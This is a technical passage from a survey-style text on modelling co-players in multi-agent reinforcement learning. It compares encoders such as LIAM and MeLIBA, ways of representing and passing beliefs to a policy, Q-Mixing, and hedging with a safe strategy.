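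They trained each version with five co-players and tested it with five others, in four simulated tasks where agents move around and, in some, send messages. The full-information version earned more with the training co-players in all four tasks, but it overfitted and did poorly with new co-players in the two communication tasks. Leaving out the reward and the end signal didn't change the local version's returns with the training co-players, but lowered its returns with new ones in the same two tasks.

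Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the local version into a method called LIAM (local information agent modelling). Its encoder $f_w$ turns the ego agent's observations and past actions into a single vector $z_t$, with no variance and no KL term. From $z_t$ the decoder must reconstruct what the co-player currently observes, $o^{-1}_t$, and predict what it does, $a^{-1}_t$. Over an episode of $H$ steps the loss is

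$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^{o}(z_t) - o^{-1}_t\big)^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a^{-1}_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

where $f^o$ and $f^\pi$ are the decoder's two outputs. The ego agent's policy takes $z_t$ as an extra input and learns at the same time, but its reinforcement learning loss does not alter the encoder.

LIAM therefore gives the policy a point estimate, $z_t$. This vector can still reflect ignorance, because an encoder that cannot distinguish two co-players does best by outputting a $z_t$ that decodes to an average of their behaviour. But the $z_t$ for a co-player known to choose at random may decode to the same probabilities, so the predictions alone do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

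### LIAM's experiments

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in a cooperative, a mixed and a competitive environment, with ten fixed co-player policies in each:

- In double speaker-listener, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They exchange messages and share a reward that depends on their distance from the right landmarks.
- In level-based foraging, two agents collect four pieces of food on a 20-by-20 grid. Some food is too heavy for one agent. The ego agent sees four cells in each direction, while its co-player sees everything.
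- In predator-prey, the ego agent is prey with a limited view and three predators hunt it. It loses a point if two or more catch it together and gains one if a single predator does.

LIAM's returns should fall between those of a recurrent policy with no explicit model of the co-player and those of a full-information baseline, whose encoder receives the co-player's real trajectory even after training. Averaged over five runs, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the full-information baseline in all three environments, and in some cases nearly matched them.

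The other baselines help explain why. LIAM earned more than a method that learns a latent variable from the ego agent's own observations and rewards, without using the co-player's trajectory in training. It also earned more than a method that learns to match the two agents' trajectories to each other. A classifier that guesses which of the ten policies it faces came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the policies use distinct message codes. In the other two environments, the classifier could not tell the policies apart, and a vector describing behaviour was more useful than a policy label.

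In double speaker-listener, LIAM predicted the co-player's action and the ego agent's own colour with over 90% accuracy after ten steps. In one episode, the ego agent was red but at step 7 inferred that it was blue and headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages, observed the co-player's reactions, and turned towards the red landmark after step 10. The latent variable had recovered both the co-player's private information and how the co-player responded to messages, which a learned $z$ usually mixes.

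LIAM's returns in double speaker-listener fell significantly when Papoudakis and colleagues removed either of the decoder's targets or either of the encoder's inputs. A variational version also did worse than the plain one, which they attribute to a KL term that restricted $z$ too much. They report no important benefit from changing the term's weight. This is evidence against assuming that representing uncertainty increases returns. But the environments did not test situations in which the agent should give up reward to learn about its co-player, and every evaluation used the ten policies from training. LIAM's design also makes it fail when the co-player's actions do not affect what the ego agent observes, in which case it learns an average over the possible trajectories.

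LIAM's targets do not suit every task either. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next action matters, whereas a chess player also needs to foresee later positions. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains separate encoders to predict the co-player's next action, its current observation, a future state and the ego agent's own future rewards. Another module, trained together with the policy, learns how much weight to give each encoder's output. Across foraging, predator-prey, poker and football tasks, this weighted combination matched or beat earlier methods that fix the target in advance.

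### Character and mental state

LIAM assumes that a co-player reacts only to what it currently observes. Tit-for-tat fits this assumption only if the observation includes the previous move, and a player that retaliates after three defections in a row fits it even less. MeLIBA therefore gives each co-player two latent variables, a fixed character $m$ and a mental state $m_t$ that may change at every step. For a player that retaliates after a certain number of defections, the character could be that number and the mental state could be the count so far.

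The data don't label which part is permanent, so MeLIBA encourages the split through its network structure. It generates $m$ from early layers of the encoder and $m_t$ from deeper ones, then feeds them into the decoder in the reverse order. The decoder is recurrent so that it can carry the mental state forward as it predicts later actions. Zintgraf and colleagues inspected the result in a repeated game of chicken, where $m$ separated three kinds of co-player and $m_t$ tracked the count.

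The split between the two variables accounts only for change within an episode. Every co-player starts the next episode with its memory reset, so neither variable represents a co-player that learns across episodes.

### Placing similar policies close together

A decoder that predicts actions does not force similar policies to have similar vectors. If two nearly identical co-players end up far apart, the ego agent's policy may have to learn the same response twice, and it has no good guide for a new co-player that resembles both. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, drop the decoder and train the encoder $\phi$ on distances:

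$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert \phi(h^i) - \phi(h^j)\rVert_2 - d(\pi^i, \pi^j)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $h^i$ and $h^j$ are the ego agent's observation histories with co-players $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is the distance between the two co-players' policies. To estimate $d$, the ego agent plays with each co-player in turn and records how often each combination of its own and the co-player's actions occurs. With discrete actions, $d$ is the sum of the KL divergences between the two sets of frequencies in both directions. With continuous actions, $d$ approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move one set of samples to turn it into the other.

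Jiang and colleagues tested the ego agent against unfamiliar opponents. In Push, a defender guards a target and chases the ego agent once it comes within a threshold distance. They trained with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0 and tested with 0.5. The vectors for 0.5 fell among those for the neighbouring thresholds. In a football task, the ego agent trained as a goalkeeper against three shooters and then faced seven new ones. In both tasks, and in a third with continuous actions, metric representations led to higher rewards than plain reinforcement learning, action prediction or a triplet loss, which pushes the vectors of different co-players apart.

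The football result shows weaknesses in the rival methods. The shooters were highly random, so the goalkeeper learned little from predicting their actions. Jiang and colleagues had also included one shooter twice, under different labels, so the triplet loss favored separating two identical policies.

Counting joint actions also loses information about their order. Suppose the ego agent always cooperates while it collects its samples. Tit-for-tat and a player that always cooperates then produce identical frequencies, so the loss places them at the same point, although the best responses to them differ. The new defender in Push also lay within the range of the old ones, which makes it an easy case for a method based on distance.

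### Representing what co-players believe

A co-player's actions depend on what it believes as well as on its policy. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to represent such beliefs. A zeroth-order belief is a distribution over the state $S_t$, given agent $i$'s history $H_t(i)$. A belief of order $l$ is a distribution over the other agent's belief of order $l-1$:

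$$B^0_t(i) = p\big(S_t \mid H_t(i)\big), \qquad B^l_t(i) = p\big(B^{l-1}_t(j) \mid H_t(i)\big)$$

The agent learns from past games to predict its co-player's beliefs, whereas an agent in an I-POMDP would have to solve the co-player's planning problem. After an episode, the agent runs its own belief network on the co-player's recorded history to find what it would have believed in the co-player's place. It then trains its first-order model, a VAE, to predict this belief from the agent's own history. The method assumes that the co-player draws the same conclusions as the agent from the same evidence.

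The training target has to be a distribution, which Moreno and colleagues approximate with $K$ samples. A small game shows why one sample is not enough. One player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and half the time hears a growl that reveals the door. A second player can hear that there was a growl but not where it came from, and must guess whether the first player will now open a door or keep listening. After a growl, the first player is certain, so all samples from its belief are the same door, whereas after silence each sample is equally likely to be either door. Ten samples are therefore all "left" with probability 1/2 after a growl and about 1/1,000 after silence, but a single sample is "left" with probability 1/2 in both cases. Agents solved the game when trained on ten samples but failed when trained on one.

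The main comparison used Running with Scissors, in which two players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid and then score their collections against each other. Each player sees only a small area around itself, so it has to infer what the other is collecting. Agents with zeroth-order or first-order beliefs clearly beat a model-free agent with the same architecture. They also beat an agent that learned to predict its opponent's observations and actions, which are the kind of targets that work for LIAM. The belief agents instead predicted the opponent's inventory, which decides the score.

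When Moreno and colleagues put three zeroth-order and three first-order agents into one population, the first-order agents earned higher average returns over eight runs. With one sample instead of ten, they did slightly worse than the zeroth-order agents. One player's gain in this game is the other's loss, so the higher returns show an advantage over less sophisticated opponents, not a benefit to everyone. Higher orders also need much more computation, which grows roughly as $(nK)^l$ for $n$ agents.

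### When the latent carries no useful information

If a decoder predicts almost as well without $z$ as with it, the encoder can raise the bound by returning the prior for every history, which makes the KL term zero. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents a case of this failure, called posterior collapse, in a model of people's preferences. The encoder's outputs carried a signal at first but soon drifted to the prior's mean and variance. Replacing $z$ with random noise then made almost no difference to the decoder's output. The same test can detect collapse in a model of co-players.

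The size of the KL term can also help detect collapse. *NashDreamer* (2026), which learns models of games with hidden information, compares it with the amount of information to be encoded. If chance picks one of $K$ equally likely outcomes, a posterior that identifies the outcome should have an average KL divergence from the prior of $\log K$, and a much smaller value indicates collapse. By the same reasoning, a latent variable that fully identifies one of ten equally likely co-players should have an average KL term of at least $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

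However, staying at the prior is correct when the history contains no evidence for updating it. *Social Processes* (2025), which forecasts behaviour in groups, trained a model on short sequences that gave no clue to which of two futures would follow. The encoder mapped all of these sequences to the same distribution but separated sequences that did contain a clue.

Moreno and colleagues counter collapse by minimising the KL term subject to a limit on the prediction error, so the encoder cannot reduce the KL term by letting the error exceed that limit. They report that this method made consistently better use of the latent variables than the standard bound.

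Even an informative latent variable may not help the policy. Papoudakis and Albrecht estimated how much information $z$ carries about which of five training co-players the agent faces (the maximum is $\log 5$, or 1.61). At the end of a predator-prey episode, the estimate was 1.39 for the local encoder and 0.85 for the full-information one, yet the full-information version earned higher returns. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Leduc poker, a simplified two-player game. Its encoder picked the right agent out of 500 in 58% of cases, compared with 39% for an older encoder trained partly to imitate the agents, but the older encoder was better at predicting how much an agent would win.

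Using the vector to choose a response is harder still. Wang and colleagues used another type of embedding to train a network to respond to any opponent, given that opponent's vector. In Leduc poker, the network earned 0.26 on average, compared with 0.08 when it was trained with random vectors and 0.92 for exact best responses.

One can test whether a trained policy relies on its model by cutting off the model's output. When Petran and Edelkamp did this with their foragers, the advantage over the plain network vanished in five of six well-trained configurations, so the policy had been using the prediction and not just benefiting from a larger network. In thick fog, against the opponent from training, a lead of 0.64 became a deficit of 0.47.

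### Co-players from outside the training population

A Gaussian prior over $z$ does not solve the problem of types missing from the list. It gives every value of $z$ some probability, but the decoder can turn those values only into behaviour it has learned to produce. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) illustrates this with a VAE trained on four cooperative policies and a two-dimensional $z$. Moving across the whole latent space produced those policies and little else. Kalai and Lehrer's condition for learning to predict a co-player can therefore fail here, as it can with a short list of types.

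Some recent designs still have this limit and return to a list of types, but learn the list from data. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) groups the vectors of many training partners into clusters. When it meets a new partner, it decodes the centre of each cluster into a prediction and shifts its belief towards the clusters whose predictions best match what the partner does. Like any posterior over types, this belief shows only which known style is closest. In *JaxAHT* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, the benefit of LIAM and MeLIBA depends on the task.

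### Behaviours that look alike until late

No encoder can tell two co-players apart before they act differently. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) measures how long recognition takes in a task where an observer must work out which agents form a team and what each team is trying to build. In episodes that lasted 7 steps, the observer identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average but the goals only after 6.4. Its final answer was always right, but would have come too late for an agent that had to act on it. In *ToMCAT* (2025), an agent with prior information about its teammate recognised the teammate's profile from the start. Without that information, the agent's character vector was not informative enough, especially early in an episode.

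More episodes help only if they contain evidence that distinguishes one kind of partner from another. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit belief about what its partner can do and updates it after each joint task. In a household simulation where each set of abilities leads to a clearly preferred plan, the error fell almost to zero within five tasks. In the cooking game Overcooked, many plans are about equally good, so a partner that never chops onions may be unable to or may have been doing something else. There, the same method still had an error of 0.18 to 0.2 after five tasks.

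The ego agent's own behaviour can also prevent it from observing evidence about the other agent's policy. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) proves that a model converges to the opponent's true strategy if the agent keeps collecting observations that together identify it. Playing a best response to the current model does not guarantee this, so the agent may have to run tests, as the hunter did.

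### A variance that is not a reliable measure of doubt

A belief is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true 70% of the time. *InfoChess* (2026), a game in which players infer where the enemy king is hidden, distinguishes calibration from low uncertainty by measuring both the entropy of a belief, which shows how spread out it is, and its cross-entropy with the true distribution, which also rises when the belief is wrong. If a player is sure of the wrong square, its belief has low entropy but high cross-entropy.

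Neural networks can produce well-calibrated beliefs. In a multi-agent task with a fixed set of hypotheses, the inference network in *ICMAPE* (2026) output probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by at most 0.02 in each of ten confidence bands, over 10,000 trajectories. This calibration could be measured because the correct hypothesis was known. A Gaussian over $z$ can't be checked in the same way, because a co-player has no true value of $z$. Researchers can test only the action probabilities decoded from it, and these combine uncertainty about the policy with randomness in the policy.

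There are also reasons to expect the Gaussian to be wrong. It has a single peak, so it cannot directly represent the belief that a partner hunts stag either 90% or 20% of the time, although Zintgraf and colleagues note that nonlinear networks can compensate for much of this. A more serious problem arises when the encoder receives the past and the decoder must predict the future, as in MeLIBA. If the two types are held fixed and the hunter's prior for the stag type is 0.6, its belief before the first round should stay at 0.6, because it has seen nothing yet. But if the decoder has to predict the next ten actions, the bound is highest at a belief of 0.86, which is enough to make the hunter choose stag.

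This happens because the bound averages the log predicted probabilities over the partner's possible actions. The average is higher for the stag type, and each extra action to be predicted widens the gap as if it were evidence for that type. Reducing the KL weight to 0.05 is equivalent to predicting twenty times as many actions, so a single future action raises the belief in the stag type that maximizes the bound to 0.96. With a continuous $z$, the encoder can achieve a still higher bound by outputting a value that decodes to 62% stag, as though the partner were known to be random.

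MeLIBA's variance is somewhat informative, since in the game of chicken it was high at first and fell as the co-player revealed its strategy. It may correctly rank situations by how much the agent knows but still give the wrong probabilities. A policy that takes $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ as inputs can partly correct for this, because it learns from its returns how to act at each pair of values, but it learns this only for the co-players in its training population.

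## Giving the belief to the policy as a sample, a mean or a distribution

Once an encoder has produced a posterior, someone has to decide how much of it the policy gets to see. Papoudakis and Albrecht draw one value of $z$ from the posterior at every step and give the policy only that value. LIAM supplies a single vector, which plays the role of a mean. MeLIBA supplies a mean and a standard deviation, and an agent with a list of types can supply the probability of each one. Written as policies, with $o_t$ for the current observation, the options are

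$$\pi(a \mid o_t, z_t)\ \text{with}\ z_t \sim q(z \mid \tau_t), \qquad \pi(a \mid o_t, \mu_t), \qquad \pi(a \mid o_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t), \qquad \pi\big(a \mid o_t, b_t(\theta_1), \ldots, b_t(\theta_K)\big)$$

### What each input leaves out

Suppose the partner in the stag game may be one of three types, which hunt stag 20%, 62% or 90% of the time, and let $z$ be that frequency. Here is what the policy would receive in three situations:

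| Input | Sure of the 62% type | 0.6 on the 90% type, 0.4 on the 20% type | Sure of the 90% type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.62 | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.62, 0 | 0.62, 0.34 | 0.9, 0 |
| Probabilities of the 20%, 62% and 90% types | 0, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0, 0, 1 |

A policy given only the mean cannot distinguish a partner known to hunt stag 62% of the time from one that may hunt it either much more or much less often. This doesn't matter in a single round, since hare is the right choice in both cases. But if the hunter can observe its partner only by hunting stag, and three more rounds follow, the right choice depends on the belief. Testing the partner this way adds 0.14 to the expected total payoff when the belief is split between the two extremes, but loses 0.52 when the partner is known to hunt stag 62% of the time, because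 the hunter learns nothing from the test. A policy that receives 0.62 in both cases must test both partners or neither, unless another input distinguishes them.

A policy given only a sample can't distinguish the split belief from certainty about the 90% type when the sample is 0.9, which happens 60% of the time under the split belief. If it treats each sample as certain, it hunts stag in 60% of rounds and averages 0.6 × 2.48 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.69, less than the 3 it would get from hare. Training can make the policy give samples less weight, but it then does so even when the belief is nearly certain. For example, if the hunter's belief in the 90% type is 0.6 half the time and 0.87 the other half, the best response to a sample of 0.9 is hare. The policy then never hunts stag, although stag would earn 0.24 more when the belief is 0.87. A policy that remembered many samples could work out how widely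 they vary, but Papoudakis and Albrecht's policy receives only the latest one.

The mean and standard deviation distinguish the three situations in the table, but not every pair of beliefs, since a belief with two peaks can have the same mean and standard deviation as a belief with one. Type probabilities preserve the whole belief but require a list of types. The mean alone can carry the same information if $z$ has one component per type, equal to 1 for that type and 0 otherwise, because the mean of $z$ is then the list of type probabilities.

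Some agents use both a distribution and a best guess. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a posterior over its teammate's current goal. The agent passes both the posterior and the most likely goal to a language model that plans its actions. If the teammate does something that contradicts the most likely goal, the agent may abandon its plan halfway, but only if that goal had been stable and sufficiently probable. An agent that kept only the most likely goal could not apply this rule, because it would not know how probable the goal was.

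In posterior sampling, a well-known way to explore, an agent draws a sample from its belief and sticks to it for a while. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), which introduces the single-agent method on which MeLIBA builds, shows that this can be slow. In its example, an agent has to find a hidden goal on a 5-by-5 grid and returns to its starting corner after every 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the cells that might hold the goal. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as an agent that knew the goal's position. VariBAD's learned policy, which receives a mean and a variance, did so from the third, whereas posterior sampling needed six episodes.

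### When a single guess is enough

The policy doesn't need a measure of uncertainty when the agent has no use for further information, as in the last round of a game or when the same action is best against every plausible type. It also doesn't need one when the agent will get evidence whatever it does, like a hunter that can watch its partner while hunting hare.

*Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning* (2022) gives an example from railways. The planner receives a measurement of the track at every step without having to ask for one, and the track's condition changes slowly. One measurement is often enough to identify the condition, so a simple method that ignores the value of information works well. Many co-players similarly reveal their habits just by playing. Giving the policy a sample then does little harm, because a draw from a narrow posterior is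 close to its mean.

### How MeLIBA trains its policy

Zintgraf and colleagues built MeLIBA for the opposite case, in which the agent may have to act differently while it is unsure. In each training game, the program draws the co-players' policies independently from a fixed population. The ego agent's objective is the Bayes-optimal one, with this population as the prior:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\Big]\Big]$$

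PPO adjusts the policy to increase this expected return, treating $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ as ordinary observations. The encoder and decoder learn separately from stored games by maximising the evidence lower bound. Training alternates between the two kinds of update.

MeLIBA gives the agent no bonus for exploring. If probing while $\sigma_t$ is large and stopping once it is small increases the total reward over the game, PPO will reinforce that pattern. After training, the networks stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new co-player only by updating its belief.

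### Chicken: an early guess is expensive

The first test was the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight:

| | Co-player swerves | Co-player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent swerves** | 1, 1 | 0, 8 |
| **Ego agent goes straight** | 8, 0 | −1, −1 |

The ego agent plays 13 rounds against one of three variants of tit-for-tat. The co-player swerves only if the ego agent has swerved in each of the last one, two or three rounds, depending on the variant. The best strategy is to keep swerving until the co-player swerves too, which reveals the variant. After that, the ego agent goes straight whenever the co-player is about to swerve, and otherwise swerves just enough times to make the co-player swerve again.

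Waiting gives totals of 49, 33 and 25 against the three variants, the most that a player who knew the variant beforehand could get. Suppose a player instead guesses in the second round that one swerve was enough, and goes straight. If the guess is right, the player can reach at most 49, the same as by waiting. If the co-player needed two or three swerves, the cars crash, the count starts again, and the player can reach at most 25 or 18, respectively. The ego agent therefore does best to wait until it is sure of the variant, which requires knowing when it is still uncertain.

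MeLIBA learned the optimal strategy, and the standard deviation of its character variable fell within a round or two. A recurrent policy with no explicit belief also learned the strategy. The agent that Zintgraf and colleagues modelled on Papoudakis and Albrecht's, which was conditioned on samples, did poorly.

The two agents also differed in other ways, so this result is not direct evidence for supplying the whole distribution. The sampling agent had no separate mental state and its decoder had no memory, so it could not properly represent a co-player that counts swerves. A fairer comparison is with a reduced MeLIBA that had both limitations but still received the mean and standard deviation. That agent also failed to solve the game but beat the sampling agent by a large margin, so sampling probably hurt performance.

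It is less clear why sampling did harm. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that random noise in such a small latent variable made PPO unstable. Giving the sampling agent ten latent components helped somewhat, as did letting the reward signal train its encoder, as Papoudakis and Albrecht had done originally. Neither change was enough to solve the game. The experiment did not include an agent that received only the mean. Such an agent would have had neither the noise nor a measure of uncertainty, so it could have shown which of the two explained the harm.

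Chicken also doesn't test the harder part of acting under uncertainty, which is whether an agent will give up reward for information. An agent that probes in this game earns as much as one that already knows the other agent's policy, so the game tests whether an agent can wait.

### Treasure Hunt: an early guess is cheap

In the second test, Treasure Hunt, two agents have 100 steps to collect coloured coins on a 10-by-10 grid and carry them to banks. Picking up a coin earns 0.1, delivering it to the bank of its colour earns 1, and delivering it to the wrong bank loses 1. Two of the three possible co-players each collect a single colour, and the third alternates between colours. The ego agent does best when it works out which colour its co-player is collecting and collects the others.

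MeLIBA averaged 10.1, the reduced version 10.0 and the sampling agent 10.2, and these differences are not significant. The recurrent policy averaged 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt to its teammate averaged 1.3.

Sampling was harmless here because the teammate walks towards the coins it wants whatever the ego agent does. The ego agent therefore gets evidence without having to act for it, and the posterior can be narrow for most of the game. A wrong guess at the start wastes a few steps out of 100, whereas in Chicken it can lose about a quarter of the total reward. The reduced model was also good enough, even for the alternating teammate, because a single latent variable could record which coin the teammate had collected last, which was the information the policy needed. MeLIBA's latent variables had five components each instead of one, which may have made small errors in them less important.

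The gap between 10 and 7.7 is evidence that modelling the teammate helps, but little evidence that representing uncertainty does, since the agent that saw only samples did as well as any. The three better agents were all trained to predict the teammate's actions. Zintgraf and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict the teammate's type from each agent's internal state. It succeeded reliably with MeLIBA and only partly with the recurrent policy. The averages come from three training runs per method, and the agents were tested with the same teammates they had trained with.

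### Averaging action values

An agent can also leave the belief out of the policy network and use it to combine responses that it has learned separately. For each type $\theta$, let $Q_\theta(o,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ after observation $o$ and then playing a best response to that type. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, average these values over the belief and take the action with the highest result:

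$$Q(o,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(o,a)$$

This method is called Q-Mixing. The belief comes from either a fixed prior or a classifier that predicts the opponent from the current observation. Conveniently, the prior can be changed by updating the mixing weights, without any new training.

They compared Q-Mixing with a network trained directly against an even mixture of the opponents. In a small football game, Q-Mixing did slightly better over the whole range of mixtures for the same amount of training data. They also tested it in Gathering, a mixed-motive game in which two players pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. There, Q-Mixing with a fixed prior also beat the directly trained network, apparently because specialists learn better responses. One specialist averaged 228 against the opponent it had trained against, compared with 208 for the directly trained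 network, although the 95% intervals overlap. Adding the classifier raised returns further but made them more variable, since misidentifying the opponent leads to a run of bad actions.

Smith and colleagues prove that the average is exact when there is a single state. With more steps to come, it is flawed because each $Q_\theta$ assumes that the agent will play a best response to $\theta$ from the next step on, which it can do only if it knows the type by then. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes the same flaw in QMDP, a general planning method that averages values over hidden states. A planner that assumes its uncertainty will be gone after the next step has no reason to give up reward to reduce it.

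The hunter with a belief of 0.6 shows the consequence. Suppose again that it can observe its partner only by hunting stag, and that $n$ rounds follow the present one. Knowing the type would bring 3.36 a round on average, so the two averaged values are

$$Q(\text{stag}) = 2.48 + 3.36\,n, \qquad Q(\text{hare}) = 3 + 3.36\,n$$

Hare is ahead by 0.52 however long the game is, so the hunter never runs a test. Over 20 rounds it expects about 66.8 but collects 60. Testing once in the first round and then making whichever choice looks better would earn it about 62.3. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP's value is always an upper bound on what an agent can achieve, so overestimates like this one are typical.

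Smith and colleagues also give a version that removes the error by updating the belief inside the calculation. It found an optimal policy in the football game in 14 iterations. But it needs a model of the environment and of what the agent would observe with each opponent, and it must go through every observation and action, so they concede that it may be infeasible in practice.

The shortcut remains popular when the belief covers many variables. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) studies teams whose members can join or leave and are not always visible. One of its agents keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles, about which teammates exist, where they are, what they just did and what types they are. Particles can represent a belief with several peaks, but the general rule for choosing an action still averages action values over the belief, so it has the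 same limitation as Q-Mixing.

### Mixing specialised policies

Another design averages the policies themselves. Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, built an agent called HORIZON for a competition in which two fleets of spaceships fight over a partly hidden map. An episode consists of five matches against the same opponent. HORIZON has four sub-policies, for aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic play, and a classifier that updates a probability for each opponent type between matches. It chooses its actions from the mixture

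$$\pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_{m=1}^{4} q(m \mid h^{\text{slow}})\; \pi^{(m)}(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h^{\text{slow}}$ is a memory that persists from match to match and $h_t$ combines it with a memory of the current match.

Over 500 test episodes, HORIZON won 72% of matches and 77% of episodes, and its win rate rose by 16 percentage points between the first match and the fifth. Without the mixture, it won 68% of matches and 72% of episodes, with a rise of 14 points. Shih and colleagues report no error bars. If each agent played 500 independent episodes, the 5-point gap in episodes won would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. The mixture may well help, but the two-part memory matters more, since removing it cut the share of episodes won to 66% and the rise between matches to 7 points.

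Drawing an action from such a mixture is the same as drawing a type from the posterior and following the policy for that type, so it has the same weakness as a sample. If each sub-policy is a best response to one type, the hunter with a belief of 0.6 hunts stag 60% of the time and earns 2.69. Averaging action values would at least have led it to hunt hare.

The difference is larger when the best action under uncertainty is not a best response to any type. Suppose a driver on a narrow road meets a car that always passes on the left or always on the right, with equal probability. Passing safely is worth 1, a collision is worth −10 and stopping is worth 0. Stopping is never the best response to a driver whose habit is known, so an agent that mixes best responses never stops, collides half the time and averages −4.5. An agent that averages each action's value over the two habits gets −4.5 for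 either side and 0 for stopping, so it stops.

HORIZON's sub-policies need not fail this way, because they share the agent's memory and train together inside the mixture, so they can learn to be cautious. During training, the agent also gets a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the map and the rules, which is largest in the early matches. Without this bonus, the improvement from first match to last fell from 16 points to 8. The bonus does not cover uncertainty about the opponent, so nothing in the design directly encourages the agent to probe the opponent's type.

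### Should rewards train the encoder?

If a policy takes the belief as an input, the reward signal can be sent back through that input to train the encoder as well. Papoudakis and Albrecht do this for the version of their method that uses only local information, but MeLIBA and LIAM do not. An ordinary recurrent policy learns only from the reward signal.

Training the encoder with reward gradients can help because good predictions don't always lead to good returns. An encoder trained only to predict may fill $z$ with details the policy can't use and leave out a small difference that decides the best response. Reward gradients push it to encode what matters for acting. *NestRL* (2026), a method for teams of humans and AI agents, uses PPO to train the encoder and policy together for a partner that is also adapting.

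When reward gradients also train the encoder, its two objectives can interfere with each other, and someone has to choose their relative weight. The most useful test is in a longer version of *VariBAD*, which used a simulated four-legged robot. Passing reward gradients into the encoder helped slightly when the robot had to find out which way to run. When it had to find an unknown goal, they could significantly reduce performance if the weights were badly set. Training also took about 66% longer, because PPO goes over each batch of experience several times and a changing encoder requires every belief to be recomputed for every update.

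A reward gradient can also change what the latent variable means. The prediction loss pushes $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ towards a posterior, if imperfectly, whereas a reward gradient pushes them towards whatever values increase the policy's returns, and these need not describe the agent's uncertainty. In Chicken, for example, the easiest way for the sampling agent to increase its returns may have been to shrink $\sigma_t$ and make its input less noisy, whether or not it had identified the co-player. This is harmless if only returns matter, but an agent that uses $\sigma_t$ to decide when to play safe needs it to keep measuring uncertainty.

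## Choosing how far to trust the belief

An agent that plays safe when it is unsure needs a policy to fall back on and a rule for when to use it. In two-player zero-sum games, the obvious fallback is the equilibrium strategy, and researchers have proved how much an agent can win or lose by departing from it. Playing safe is harder with teammates, or with co-players whose interests only partly conflict with the agent's own.

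### What a wrong belief costs

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The ego agent believes that its opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them. Here is what three policies earn per round if the belief is right, if the opponent in fact favours scissors in the same proportion, and if the opponent has worked out what the agent is doing:

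| Ego agent's policy | Half rock, as believed | Half scissors | Always scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss between these two policies | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each action a third of the time. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) explains that an equilibrium strategy does not lose in a two-player zero-sum game, even to an opponent who looks for weaknesses, but it does not necessarily benefit from the opponent's weaknesses either. Playing each action a third of the time only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock.

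Suppose the agent thinks its belief is right with probability $p$ and expects to meet the scissors player otherwise. Paper then has an expected payoff of $0.25p - (1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. The coin toss has exactly half that expected payoff, so an agent that trusts its $p$ and wants the highest expected payoff has no reason to mix. Mixing makes sense for an agent that wants to limit its worst loss or has no good estimate of $p$. Agents often lack a good estimate because a posterior over types doesn't give the probability that none of the listed types is correct.

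### The price of hedging

Li and colleagues study a compromise in which an agent plays the best response to its belief with probability $\lambda$ and a safe strategy otherwise. They measure the agent's missed opportunity, which is how far it falls short of the best possible payoff when the belief is right, and its risk, which is the largest shortfall that any wrong belief can cause.

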